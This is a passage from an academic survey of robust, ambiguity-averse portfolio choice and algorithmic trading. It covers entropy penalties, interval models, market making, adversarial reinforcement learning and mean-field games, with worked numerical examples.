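3. Hansen and Sargent keep p constant at 1/ψ. Maenhout makes it proportional to the value itself, p = (1 − γ)V/ψ, which is positive because V has the same sign as 1 − γ.
4. With this utility, V is W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) times a function of time, so every term in the braces contains the factor (1 − γ)V. Dividing by it leaves π(m − d) − ½γσ²π² + d²/(2ψσ²).
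5. Nature's best choice is d = ψσ²π. Substituting it gives πm − ½(γ + ψ)σ²π², and the investor's best choice is π = m/((γ + ψ)σ²).

At ψ = 2 she holds 25%. Nature's cut is then two points, so she behaves exactly like a Merton investor who believes that the excess return is 3%. If 5% is the truth, she gives up the equivalent of a sixth of a point a year compared with holding 42%. If 3% is the truth, she gains the same amount. The entropy of the shift is only 0.005 a year, so decades of returns would hardly tell her which is right. (Economists often choose ψ by detection-error probabilities, which measure how often a statistical test would confuse the two models.)

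The rule is also Merton's rule with risk aversion γ + ψ, or 5. Maenhout shows that the investor is observationally equivalent to one with recursive preferences, which separate dislike of risk from dislike of consumption that varies over time. He also finds that in a market of such investors, robustness raises the premium on stocks and lowers the interest rate, and that reasonable parameters produce a premium of 4% to 6%. Adding ψ to γ does not work for every objective, though. *Robust Time-inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Controls* (Han, Pun and Wong, 2023) studies mean-variance investors whose plans are not dynamically consistent, and finds numerically that ambiguity aversion raises effective risk aversion faster than linearly when it depends on wealth.

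### An interval for the return, and when to stay out

A maxmin investor might treat every excess return within c percentage points of her estimate, m = 5%, as possible. If c is 3, the worst return from owning the stock is 2%, and she puts 0.02/0.12, or 17%, of her wealth in it. If c is 6, the return may lie anywhere from −1% to 11%. She could then lose 1% a year by owning the stock or 11% by selling it short, so she holds none. In general, she invests a share (m − c)/(γσ²) when m is above c and stays out when m is between −c and c. The bound c is Chen and Epstein's limit on the drift distortion, with c = κσ.

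Dow and Werlang (1992) found such a no-trade range in a single-period model. As with the bets on a rise or a fall, a Bayesian stays out at only one price, while the maxmin investor stays out over a range of prices. This is because the worst case lowers her expected return by the full c, even on the first share she buys. For Maenhout's investor the reduction is ψσ²π, which shrinks to zero as her position does, so she always owns some stock when m is positive.

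The width of the interval can be based on the estimation error. In a one-period model, Garlappi and colleagues (2007) let Nature choose any mean return within that error. After 44 years of data the standard error is 3 percentage points, so c = 6 gives roughly the usual 95% confidence interval. It seems excessive for such an investor to still own no stock after 44 years, since staying out costs her about a percentage point a year if her estimate is right. But many households own no stock, and Easley and O'Hara (2009) attribute this kind of non-participation to a rational wish to avoid ambiguity.

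With c = 2 the interval rule gives 25%, the same as the penalty with ψ = 2. The two rules separate once the estimate changes:

| Rule | m = 2% | m = 5% | m = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return known (Merton) | 17% | 42% | 67% |
| Bayesian, prior standard deviation 2% | 16% | 39% | 63% |
| Penalty, ψ = 2 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Interval, c = 2 points | 0% | 25% | 50% |

### Why Maenhout rescaled the penalty

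When the penalty per unit of entropy is constant, as in Hansen and Sargent, Nature can sometimes drive the value of every risky position to minus infinity. Suppose the investor has exponential utility, −exp(−aW), and her wealth is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. If Nature lowers the mean by n standard deviations, expected utility is −exp(½a²s² + asn) and the penalty is n²/(2ψ). Nature minimises the sum of the two. Take as = 1 and ψ = 0.01. A shift of 5 standard deviations lowers expected utility from −1.6 to about −245 but adds a penalty of 1,250, so the sum rises. A shift of 10 standard deviations lowers expected utility to about −36,000 and adds a penalty of only 5,000, so the sum falls. For larger shifts, the exponential grows faster than the quadratic penalty, and the sum falls without limit.

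A smaller position, a smaller ψ or a higher expected wealth changes the point at which this happens but doesn't prevent it. Every risky position is therefore worth minus infinity, and the investor keeps all her money in cash. The entropy formula gives this value because the expectation of exp(ψ exp(−aW)), the exponential of a lognormal variable, is infinite. Skiadas (2003), in *Robust control and recursive utility*, rules out such cases by assuming that exponential moments of utility are finite. That assumption fails for the investor with γ = 3 at any fixed positive fraction of stock, including Merton's 42%.

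A constant penalty per unit of entropy also makes the investor's caution depend on the scale of her wealth, as it did with the $100 and one-dollar bets. Maenhout's scaling makes the penalty proportional to utility, so ψ becomes a pure number. Log utility needs no scaling, because a change of units only adds a constant to it. With log utility, the entropy formula gives −(1/ψ) ln E^P[W^(−ψ)], which ranks plans as an investor with risk aversion 1 + ψ would. Maenhout's formula for risk aversion, γ + ψ, extends this to other values of γ.

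Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, objected to an earlier version of Maenhout's paper. A constant penalty parameter is weakly linked to maxmin because, at the optimum, it acts as the Lagrange multiplier on a limit to total entropy. This link holds only for the optimal plan, not for the investor's ranking of other plans. Once the parameter depends on V, the theorem behind the link no longer applies. Pathak argues that anyone who wants choices to be independent of the scale of wealth should build this into the preferences instead of altering an optimality condition to get a tidy solution. He adds that a limit on lifetime entropy is supposed to let the worst case vary over time, whereas Maenhout's worst case is the same cut every year. If the investor fears a constant cut, the interval model produces it and has an axiomatic basis.

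Skiadas partly answers this. He proves that the criterion with a constant penalty coefficient is a form of recursive utility, and extends the result to Maenhout's variable coefficient, so the preferences are at least well defined. Pathak replies that this brings them no closer to maxmin. Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023), in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing*, go further by starting from limits on entropy. If a limit has to hold along every path of returns, the investor behaves as in the interval model. They show that Maenhout's scaling is equivalent to an approach of this kind, and call this a "rigorous justification" of the scaling. The equivalence also supports much of Pathak's point, since the interval model was his alternative. But the ψ that matches a given c depends on the estimate m. The matching ψ is γc/(m − c), so with c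 = 2 it is 2 when m is 5% but 1 when m is 8%. An economist who keeps ψ fixed across markets is therefore changing the set of models the investor fears.

Balter and colleagues also consider an investor with a single entropy limit across all years and paths. To keep her plans consistent, they treat the entropy Nature has left as a state variable, like wealth. Nature can now make the worst-case return depend on what has happened so far, and an investor with γ above 1 fears that bad years lead to more bad years. If returns reversed instead, losses would come with better prospects and stock would partly hedge itself, so Nature chooses persistence. After a run of losses the investor may leave the market altogether. She then behaves like the Bayesian who lowers her estimate after bad years, although she has learned nothing. With log utility she has no wish to hedge, and this fear disappears.

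### Several assets and uncertain volatility

With one stock, ambiguity aversion is hard to tell from risk aversion. With several, an investor who trusts some estimates more than others changes the mix of her stocks as well as the total she invests in them. Uppal and Wang (2003), in *Model Misspecification and Underdiversification*, find that when ambiguity about the joint distribution of returns is high, small differences in ambiguity between stocks produce a poorly diversified portfolio.

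To see the effect in Pathak's version with intervals, suppose two uncorrelated stocks each have m = 5% and σ = 20%. If c is zero for one and 0.5 percentage points for the other, the investor holds 42% and 37.5%. If c is 4 points for one and 4.5 for the other, she holds 8% and 4%. The half-point difference in c reduces the holding by about a tenth in the first case and by half in the second.

Ambiguity can even raise an investor's total holdings of risky assets above Merton's, with one asset up and the other down, as Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004) show in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*. For example, suppose stock A has an excess return of 2.5% and a volatility of 10%, stock B has 5% and 20%, and their correlation is 0.8. Merton's rule for two assets gives 46% in A and 23% in B. If the investor allows for an error of half a percentage point in B's return only, she cuts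 B to 12% and raises A to 65%, so her total goes from 69% to 76%. A is a close substitute for B with half the volatility, so she needs more of it to replace what she sells. Mukerji and colleagues also let ambiguity differ between assets, and use this to explain why cautious investors hold a different mix of risky assets from bold ones, whereas in standard theory they hold less of the same mix.

If σ may lie anywhere between 16% and 24%, the worst case is 24% whether the investor owns the stock or is short of it, and she holds 0.05/(3 × 0.0576), or 29%. Unlike doubt about the expected return, doubt about volatility creates no range in which she stays out of the stock, because the penalty for risk grows with π² and is negligible for a small position. Relative entropy cannot compare models with different volatilities, so Ismail and Pham (2019) use a set of models instead of an entropy penalty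 to treat an uncertain covariance matrix for several assets. A constant volatility can be estimated almost exactly from frequent data, so the doubt is most reasonable where volatility changes over time.

### Learning without trusting the model

Several authors combine the Bayesian investor's learning from prices with the robust investor's doubt about her model, which have so far been treated separately. Chen, Ju and Miao, in *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Ambiguous Return Predictability*, consider an investor who has two models, one in which returns are predictable and one in which they are not. She updates the weights on the models and then shifts them towards the one that is worse for her, so she invests more cautiously than a Bayesian would.

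Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, split the variance of final wealth into the average variance when the mean return is known and the variance that comes from not knowing the mean. An ambiguity-averse investor puts a heavier weight on the second part. For a fixed π and without compounding, this gives π = m/(γσ² + δvT), where γ is the weight on the first part and δ is the weight on the second. With the 2% prior, the investor holds 38% if δ is 3, the same as γ, and 25% if δ is 20. Bäuerle and MacKay solve the harder problem in which she may revise π after seeing prices, reducing it to a linear equation when the prior has finitely many possible returns and to an integral equation when it is continuous. In their examples, ambiguity-averse investors generally hold less of the risky assets.

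Another approach is to let the interval change with the data. In *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity* (2026), the investor guards against a set of estimates around her current Bayesian one, and the size of the set may vary with time and her observations. This might help only slowly. If her estimate stays at 5%, her interval extends two standard errors on each side, and she does not hedge against later changes, she buys her first share after 64 years of data.

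The prior may also be in doubt. Experts choose it in practice, as *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) notes. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) protects the investor against errors in the prior and uses data to set the amount of protection. It uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

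Au (2026), in *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection*, leaves the prior unchanged and lets Nature distort the prices from which the investor learns, so the same distortion affects both her returns and her estimate. Her loss is the squared distance between her final wealth and a target. Au keeps the penalty per unit of entropy constant, which does not ruin the investor because she can trade continuously and so limit her losses on the worst paths. The robust position has the same sign as the ordinary one but is smaller, and it shrinks towards zero when she is very far from the target. Nature pushes the expected excess return towards zero but never past it.

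The ordinary strategy does much worse under the same criterion. She holds more stock the further she falls behind, and if she is certain of a nonzero excess return, she keeps buying along paths on which the stock earns nothing. Her worst-case loss is then infinite for every positive ψ, again because of the exponential of a lognormal variable. A normal prior prevents this, since on such paths her estimate drifts towards zero and she stops buying. Learning does not prevent it under every prior, however. Au compares two priors for the Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by volatility). One is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation ½, and the other puts equal weight on ½ and 1½, so they have the same mean and variance. Under the second, the worst-case loss is still infinite, because her estimate cannot fall below ½ however bad the data are, and she keeps buying.

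## Executing orders and making markets when the price model is in doubt

An investor who doubts her estimate of the return can hold less stock. But the trader with 100,000 shares to sell by the end of the day already owns them, and selling them quickly costs her money through temporary impact, so her doubt about the drift can only change how she spreads the sale over the day.

### Doubt as a charge on inventory

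In the reference model P, the drift α enters the trader's Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation only through the term αq. An ambiguity-averse trader lets Nature choose the drift:

1. Nature replaces α with η. This produces relative entropy at the rate (η − α)²/(2σ²), and Nature pays 1/ψ for each unit of it.
2. The term αq becomes min over η of { ηq + (η − α)²/(2ψσ²) }.
3. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so q + (η − α)/(ψσ²) = 0 and η = α − ψσ²q.
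4. Putting this back into the expression gives αq − ½ψσ²q².

Nature therefore shifts the drift by −ψσ²q, and the trader's equation is unchanged except for an added running penalty φq², where φ = ψσ²/2. Cartea and colleagues proved this equivalence for market makers, and the same algebra applies to a seller. Trading models often included such a penalty already. Cartea and Jaimungal used one in 2015 for the practical reason that it controls inventory well, a choice the later paper calls ad hoc.

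Nature always shifts the drift against the trader's position, as it did under a fixed limit on the drift distortion, but here the shift grows with her inventory and is zero when she holds nothing. Volatility now matters to her even though she cares only about expected money, because in a noisier market Nature can shift the drift further for the same entropy. The constant penalty per unit of entropy, which ruined the investor with exponential utility, does no harm here because this trader's loss grows in proportion to the shift, while the penalty grows with its square.

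### Selling by a deadline

Suppose the reference drift is zero and she must sell all her q₀ shares by time T. Linear permanent impact costs her ½λq₀² on any schedule, so she can ignore it. What remains is to minimise the total over the day of kν² + φq², the cost of trading fast plus the charge on the shares she still holds. The best path satisfies k d²q/dt² = φq, and with q₀ shares at the start and none at the end the solution is

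q(t) = q₀ sinh(c(T − t))/sinh(cT), with c = √(φ/k).

Here sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. When c is close to zero, she sells at a nearly constant rate. As c rises, she sells more at the beginning. At cT = 2, she has 32% of her shares left at half-time, compared with 50% for a trader who trusts the driftless model.

With the earlier figures (k of one dollar per million shares a day, σ of $1 and one day to sell), three strengths of ambiguity aversion give these schedules:

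| | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.000001 | ψ = 0.000008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cT | 0 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Worst-case drift at the start, per day | 0 | −10 cents | −80 cents |
| Shares left at half-time | 50,000 | 47,000 | 32,400 |
| Average holding over the day | 50,000 | 48,000 | 38,100 |
| Cost of temporary impact | $10,000 | $10,050 | $11,890 |

The most cautious seller pays about $1,890 more in temporary impact than one who trusts the price model, and holds about 11,900 fewer shares on average. She recovers the extra cost if the price drifts down by more than about 16 cents a day. She comes out about $4,000 ahead if it drifts down by 50 cents a day, but gets nothing for the extra cost if there is no drift.

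Past prices alone would hardly justify so much caution. A drift of minus 80 cents is eight times the standard error from a hundred days of data. The middle column fits the data better, and its schedule is almost even and costs about $50 extra. A seller might still choose a higher ψ if she suspects that today is unusual, for example because another large holder is selling the same stock. She could rarely detect the worst-case model in the last column from one day's prices, since its relative entropy over the whole day is only about 0.07.

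Almgren and Chriss had found the same curve for a trader who dislikes the variance of her proceeds. A trader who is certain that the drift will follow the worst-case path, starting at minus 80 cents and fading to zero, would also sell on this schedule. But the drift that the ambiguity-averse seller fears depends on the size and direction of her order. If she had half as many shares to sell, she would fear half the drift, and a trader with the same data who had to buy 100,000 shares would fear a rise.

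### A seller who learns

A Bayesian seller treats the drift as a fixed unknown number with a normal prior, and revises her estimate m_t as prices arrive, after subtracting her own impact. If she cares only about expected money, her best selling rate with q shares left at time t is

q/(T − t) − m_t(T − t)/(4k).

The first term spreads the remaining shares evenly over the remaining time, and the second makes her trade faster when she expects the price to fall and slower when she expects it to rise. The variance of her estimate does not appear in either term. Her best guess of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate, and her trading costs are quadratic, so she plans as if the estimate were certain and adjusts her trading later.

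If the Bayesian's prior mean is zero, she starts at 100,000 shares a day, like the trader who trusts the driftless model. The most cautious seller in the table starts at about 207,000. Suppose the price has fallen $1 by noon and the Bayesian has 50,000 shares left. With a prior standard deviation of 10 cents, her drift estimate moves to minus 1 cent, and she speeds up by about 1%. With a prior standard deviation of 50 cents, it moves to minus 22 cents, and she speeds up to about 128,000 shares a day. With the same prior, she would have slowed to about 72,000 if the price had risen $1.

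A vaguer prior thus makes the Bayesian respond more to the price. The ambiguity-averse seller's penalty depends only on her inventory, so she fixes her whole schedule at the opening and follows it whatever the price does. She gives up what she could have learned about the drift from the day's prices, which is very little if the drift is usually small, but a good deal on a day when it is large.

### Two kinds of doubt in one sale

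*Robust mean field control* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a single large investor who must sell everything by a deadline and has doubts about more than one part of the model. Her best schedule responds to the price. Her selling pushes the price down, and so does her average selling rate over all the ways the price could move, which stands in for the smaller "child orders" that a large sale generates. Part of the effect on the price fades with time.

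Nature can add two terms to the drift. The first is a random process that may depend on the price's history. It represents doubt about the probability law, and its penalty is relative entropy, as above. The second is a path that Nature must fix in advance. It represents doubt about parameters that the investor believes are not random, and the penalty is the path's squared size.

Whether the drift is fixed in advance or can respond to events matters when the investor's position depends on the price. If her strategy leaves her 10,000 shares long in half of all scenarios and 10,000 short in the other half, a fixed drift can't hurt her on average, because her losses in one half are offset by gains in the other. But a drift that responds to events can be negative when she is long and positive when she is short, so that she loses money in both halves.

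Let p be the trader's exposure to the price. Doubt about the probability law adds a penalty proportional to E[p²], while doubt about the parameters adds one proportional to (E[p])². E[p²] exceeds (E[p])² by the variance of p. A seller who follows a fixed schedule has the same exposure in every scenario, so this variance is zero and both kinds of doubt affect her in the same way.

Because of the squared average, the investor cannot evaluate her position one scenario at a time. Her value function depends on the whole distribution of positions she might hold. This distribution is the mean field in what the paper calls mean-field control, so the problem doesn't require an equilibrium among many investors. Liao and colleagues prove that the resulting equation has a unique smooth solution under conditions on the impact costs and penalties, and they explicitly solve a version with quadratic costs.

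Liao and colleagues simulate trading in one asset over one unit of time, with a default coefficient of 0.1 on each doubt. When they raise these coefficients, the paths of the investor's position bunch together. They explain that an investor who trusts her model less keeps closer to a benchmark path despite random price movements. A Bayesian's paths would spread further apart as her prior became vaguer, since she would react more to each price change. However, the evidence is a chart of a few simulated paths, and the same bunching appears when they raise a direct penalty on the variance of the position. The paths alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the investor is ambiguity-averse or just dislikes an unpredictable inventory.

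### Quotes, market orders and fills

A market maker posts a price at which she will buy and a higher price at which she will sell, and tries to earn the difference repeatedly rather than complete a given order. Her quotes are limit orders, which wait in the exchange's order book until someone sends a market order, an instruction to trade at once at the best prices available. The depth δ of a quote is its distance from the midprice, which is halfway between the best buying and selling prices in the book. A deeper quote earns more when a market order fills it, but fewer market orders reach it.

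In the reference model of Cartea and colleagues, market orders arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each one fills a quote at depth δ with probability e^(−bδ). If inventory did not matter, the market maker would maximise δe^(−bδ), which gives a depth of 1/b. In their main example b is 15 per dollar, so the depth is 6.7 cents and about 37% of market orders fill the quote.

Inventory changes this. With v(q) as the value of holding q shares, beyond their price, her best depths are

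- selling: 1/b + v(q) − v(q − 1)
- buying: 1/b + v(q) − v(q + 1)

In the example, she trades for ten seconds, may hold at most three shares long or short, and pays q² cents to close a position of q shares at the end. So v(q) is −q² cents in the last instant. If she owns two shares then, she offers to sell at 3.7 cents above the midprice and to buy at 11.7 cents below it. These depths add up to 15.3 cents. They would add up to 13.3 cents if she could ignore inventory, and the total is larger here because v is concave.

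In the paper, the market maker can have a different level of ambiguity aversion for each of three parts of her model. If all three levels are equal, the penalty is relative entropy divided by ψ, as before.

Doubt about the drift adds the running charge φq², which makes v more sharply curved. The market maker's quotes then favour reducing her inventory more strongly, and the sum of the two depths grows. With ψ = 20 and a volatility of one cent over one second, she plans for the price to fall by 0.4 cents a second when she owns two shares. Cartea and colleagues see the wider quotes as protection against adverse selection, the losses from trading with people who know more about where the price is going.

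A market maker who doubts her estimate of how often market orders arrive plans for fewer of them, especially on the side where her quote is most likely to fill. With an ambiguity aversion of 6, she plans for 1.7 market buy orders a second instead of 2 when her sell quote is 6.7 cents deep, and 1.6 when it is 3.7 cents deep. She expects unwanted shares to be harder to sell later, so she tries to sell them sooner. Her quotes again tilt more, and their total depth grows.

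When the market maker doubts the fill probability, she plans for a worst case in which orders arrive at the same rate but are less likely to reach her quote. This hurts her more when she expects to earn more per trade, so she accepts smaller, more frequent gains. Her starting depth falls from 1/b to (1/ψ) ln(1 + ψ/b), which is 6.1 cents instead of 6.7 at ψ = 3. The narrower quotes leave her more exposed to better-informed traders.

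When a market maker doubts her model's drift, arrivals and fills all at once, the relative strengths of these doubts determine whether she quotes wider or narrower than one who trusts the model. With ambiguity aversions of 20 for the drift, 10 for arrivals and 1 for fills, her quotes are wider until shortly before the close. With aversions of 10, 1 and 2, they are narrower. Cartea and colleagues point out that the usual exponential risk aversion cannot produce both effects, because at a given time and inventory, increasing it can move a quote in only one direction. Doubting parts of the model to different degrees is therefore not equivalent to being risk-averse, though a market maker who doubts only the drift is hard to distinguish from a risk-averse one.

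### Does it make money?

To test these strategies, Cartea and colleagues simulated a market that departs from all three parts of the reference model. Market buy orders push the drift up for about a second, and sell orders push it down. Orders come in clusters, because each one sets off 0.9 more on average. The parameter b also jumps when orders arrive and then reverts. The market maker knows the long-run averages (two orders a second on each side, b = 27 and zero drift) and believes the actual values stay constant at those levels. For each combination of aversions, the team ran 30,000 simulations in which she trades for 300 seconds.

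Across the charts, average profit is between about $6.50 and $6.80, and its standard deviation is between about $0.80 and $1.05. The Sharpe ratio, here average profit divided by standard deviation, is between about 6.6 and 8. Aversion to doubt about the drift raises the Sharpe ratio, mainly by making profit less variable. Over some ranges, aversion to doubt about arrivals and fills raises average profit and leaves the Sharpe ratio roughly unchanged.

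These gains are useful but moderate. A market maker who ignored ambiguity and penalized inventory could get the same improvement as one who doubts the drift, since the two approaches are equivalent. The simulated errors are also exactly the kinds that the strategy guards against, and the comparison includes no market maker who learns from orders as they arrive.

### Training against an adversary

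Nature can also be a computer program trained alongside the trader. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a market maker by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in a simulated market, against an adversary trained at the same time. At each of 200 steps, the adversary observes the market maker's inventory and sets the drift, the arrival rate and the fill parameter, and it gains whatever the market maker loses. There is no entropy penalty, but the adversary must keep each parameter within a range, so this market maker is closer to the maxmin trader with an interval than to the one with a multiplier.

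They could work out the equilibrium for a one-step game. The adversary picks the lowest permitted drift when the market maker is long and the highest when she is short. Its choice does not depend on the size of her inventory, whereas in Cartea and colleagues' model the drift worsens with every share added to her position.

In the full game, Spooner and Savani compared this training with training on fixed parameters and on parameters drawn at random for each run. The adversarially trained market maker did better on the standard measures, including the Sharpe ratio, whether or not the test market contained an adversary. It also learned to act risk-averse without any penalty on inventory in its reward. We would expect this from the algebra of the drift, since a hostile drift itself penalizes inventory. *Robust Market Making* (2025) uses a similar zero-sum game with a more recent learning algorithm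 and builds the trained adversary into the simulated market, where it resets the parameters at every step.

In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) retested the 2020 method in markets where orders cluster and trades move the price. Adversarial training beat random training in only 9 of 19 test markets, as measured by the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. They attribute this to the clustering, the combination of strong drift with frequent trading, and the liquidity conditions in some of the markets.

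Their complete results suggest that price drift is a simpler explanation for much of the split. Adversarial training won in all six markets where the price drifted up and lost in all five where it drifted down. The randomly trained market maker finished about 1.5 units short on average in every market, and a short position gains when the price falls. With no clustering or impact, it earned 27 on average when the price drifted down and 15 when it drifted up, compared with 22 and 18 for the adversarially trained one. In the worst of the 19 markets, the average of the worst outcomes was −1.8 for random training and +1.0 for adversarial training. A maxmin trader judges a method by its worst market rather than its number of wins, so adversarial training is still better by her standard.

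Yang and Xu then added a memory module, a network that keeps track of the order of recent events. The new version beat the original adversarial method in all 19 markets and random training in 18. The module may not account for all of the improvement, because the adversary in the new version also controlled clustering and price impact during training. In the plain market without drift, clustering or impact, the new strategy earned 27.0 on average, while a strategy trained in that market earned 15.0. A strategy tested in the market it was trained for should be hard to beat, so some of the improvement probably reflects better learning rather than robustness.

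*Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates the range of models that a market maker considers from how conservatively she responds to the bad ones. In simulations and in market data, how conservatively she responded had much more influence on her behaviour than the range of models. Robustness helped in liquid markets, where wide quotes lose her less because another order soon arrives. In illiquid markets, too much robustness could reduce profits because she missed trades.

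### An insider who doubts the market maker

In all these models, ambiguity makes a trader want a smaller position. Vitale (2017), in *Robust Trading for Ambiguity-averse Insiders*, finds that ambiguity can instead make an informed trader send larger orders. The insider in his model knows a company's current profitability. The market maker does not, so he estimates it from dividends and the total of all orders, and sets the price accordingly. That total combines the insider's order with those of liquidity traders, who trade for unrelated reasons. The insider's order is proportional to the gap between the true profitability and the market maker's estimate, and each order reveals some of her information and narrows the gap.

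Vitale takes this model from Chau and Vayanos but has the insider suspect that the market maker does not form his estimate as the model prescribes. He may overlook a pattern in the liquidity traders' orders, or skew his prices to manage his own inventory. She cannot see the liquidity traders' orders, so when his estimate looks strange, she can't tell whether their orders or his method caused it. She therefore maximises her profit against the worst distortion of his beliefs, subject to a limit or, equivalently, a penalty on the distortion's relative entropy.

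When trading is nearly continuous, the size of her orders relative to the gap is proportional to

√(2a + r + 2ψσ_gσ_l),

where a is the speed at which profitability returns to its long-run average, r is the interest rate, and σ_g and σ_l are the volatilities of profitability and of liquidity trading. (Vitale writes θ for 2ψ and measures profits in normalised units.) With values that Chau and Vayanos estimated for Coca-Cola shares, a is zero, r is 0.02 and σ_g is 0.62, and they set σ_l to 1. Raising ψ from zero to one half then takes the square root from 0.14 to 0.8, so she trades nearly six times as aggressively. Prices absorb her information sooner. In an example with hourly trading and more liquidity traders, the market maker's pricing error halves in about 12 days when ψ is zero and in about 4 days when ψ is one half.

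The insider's unused information is like the seller's unsold shares. Its value depends on a gap that Nature can narrow, so waiting exposes her to doubt. She accepts lower expected profits to take them early. The maxmin investor who stays out of the stock market doubts the asset's payoff, and can escape that doubt by owning none. Vitale gives three reasons why his result differs from such cases: his insider doubts how the market maker sets the price rather than what the asset is worth, she accounts for her own effect on the price, and she plans over many periods. As with the other entropy penalties, a suitably risk-averse insider would trade the same way.

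In this equilibrium, the market maker does form his beliefs as the model prescribes, so the insider's fear is groundless, but she never finds this out. Vitale defends this by arguing that if her uncertainty is small, she may be unable to learn the true pricing rule. The market maker also knows exactly how aggressively she trades, which is a strong assumption because her aggressiveness depends on her private doubts about him.

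## A large crowd of Bayesian traders

The traders in the previous section faced at most two opponents. On most days, though, many funds have large orders to complete by the close, and their combined trading moves the price for all of them. Each trader therefore has to forecast the others' trades as well as the price. The traders in this section are Bayesian. They may be unsure of the drift and may disagree about it, but each trusts her own model.

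### Crowding

In the game of Cardaliaguet and Lehalle, the only drift comes from the crowd's average trading rate μ, so dS = λμ dt + σ dW. Traders affect one another through how fast they trade and not through what they hold. Each pays a running penalty φq² and a final penalty Aq² on any shares left at the deadline. If everyone has the same φ and A, the average inventory E(t) follows a single equation:

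1. A trader who takes μ as given solves 0 = ∂v/∂t + λμq − φq² + max over ν of { ν ∂v/∂q − kν² }. Her best rate is ν = (∂v/∂q)/(2k).
2. Differentiating with respect to q along her best path gives 2kq″ = 2φq − λμ.
3. Averaging over all traders replaces q with E, and in equilibrium μ = E′. So 2kE″ + λE′ − 2φE = 0, with kE′ + AE = 0 at the deadline.

To isolate the effect of the crowd, set φ to zero and make everyone finish the day with no shares. Keep k at one dollar per million shares a day, and suppose that the average trader has 100,000 shares to sell and that the crowd's selling lowers the price by 40 cents over the day. With t in days, the solution is

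E(t) = 100,000 (e^(−2t) − e^(−2))/(1 − e^(−2)).

Three traders in this crowd would hold the following positions at midday:

| Position at the start | Midday, without the crowd | Midday, in the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 shares to sell | 50,000 | 26,900 |
| None | 0 | −23,100 |
| 100,000 shares to buy | −50,000 | −73,100 |

The seller has no doubts and no dislike of inventory, yet she has fewer shares left than the most cautious ambiguity-averse seller in the earlier table, who had 32,400. She sells quickly because everyone else is about to push the price down. The trader with no order sells short in the morning and buys back later, and the buyer waits for the lower price. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle describe all three patterns. They also find that the crowd unloads faster when λ or φ is large or k is small, while a larger A speeds up unloading mostly near the deadline.

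The rush to sell early leaves the average seller about $3,100 worse off than if everyone sold evenly. Temporary impact costs her about $13,100 in equilibrium instead of $10,000, while permanent impact costs her $20,000 on any schedule that everyone follows. An agreement to sell evenly would not last, because a seller who broke it by selling early would gain about $3,300.

Cardaliaguet and Lehalle also report settings in which the crowd as a whole reverses direction before the deadline, which they think might interest regulators. Their equation seems to rule this out. If E stopped falling while still positive, the equation would give E″ = φE/k > 0, so E would rise from then on and could not satisfy the condition at the deadline. If E fell below zero, it would keep falling and fail the same condition. A single trader can still reverse, as the one with no order does.

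An equilibrium of this kind requires traders to know the crowd's path in advance. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle show that traders can instead learn it by repeating the same day many times, even if they don't know they are playing a game. Each trader plans against an estimate of the crowd's flow, then after the close moves that estimate part of the way towards a noisy measurement of the day's actual flow. If λ is small enough, the estimates end up close to the equilibrium path, with an error proportional to the noise.

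In the example, suppose everyone expects no flow on the first day and, on each later day, the same flow as the day before. The average seller then has 50,000 shares left at midday on day one, 25,000 on days two and three, and 27,100 on day four, already close to the equilibrium figure of 26,900. Real days differ, and a fund's orders today may have little to do with its orders yesterday.

### A hidden drift

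Casgrain and Jaimungal (2018), in *Mean Field Games with Partial Information for Algorithmic Trading*, add a hidden drift. A trader observes only the price and her own inventory, and must infer both the drift and the crowd's behavior from them. All traders share one model and see the same price, so they form the same estimate of the drift, and each can compute the average trading rate it implies. Like the Bayesian seller earlier, each trader plans with her current estimate in place of the true drift. The equilibrium has a closed form.

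In the simulation, 30 traders trade an asset whose price tends to return to a hidden level of either $4.95 or $5.05. The level switches about once a day on average. It starts low and jumps at midday, and the traders recognise both the starting level and the jump from the price alone. The less risk-averse group buys in the morning because it expects a switch upwards before the close. After the jump it goes short, but takes a smaller position because there is less time for another switch.

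### Traders who disagree

In *Partial Information*, all traders would give the same answer if asked for the probability of the high level. Casgrain and Jaimungal (2018), in *Mean-Field Games with Differing Beliefs for Algorithmic Trading*, divide the crowd into groups with different models. For group i, with probability measure P_i, the price follows

dS = (α_i + λμ) dt + dM_i,

where α_i is the drift that the group believes in, which may be random and hidden, and M_i is noise that has no drift under P_i. (The full model also lets groups disagree about λ.) Each trader sees the price, the average trading rate of every group and her own inventory, but not the inventories of others. With X_T as her final cash, she maximises

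E^(P_i)[ X_T + q_T(S_T − A_i q_T) − φ_i ∫ q_t² dt ].

The groups must agree on which events are possible, so they can disagree about the drift but not about the volatility. Relative entropy cannot compare models with different volatilities for the same reason.

In the paper's main example, traders agree on the two possible hidden levels and disagree only about which one the day starts with. Suppose optimists give the high level a 90% chance, pessimists give it 10%, and the level stays fixed. If the day's prices are 100 times more probable under the high level than under the low one, Bayes' rule raises the optimists' probability to 99.9% and the pessimists' to 92%, narrowing the gap between them from 80 percentage points to about 8.

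In equilibrium, if ν̄ lists the groups' average trading rates and q̄ their average inventories,

2kν̄ = g₁ + g₂q̄.

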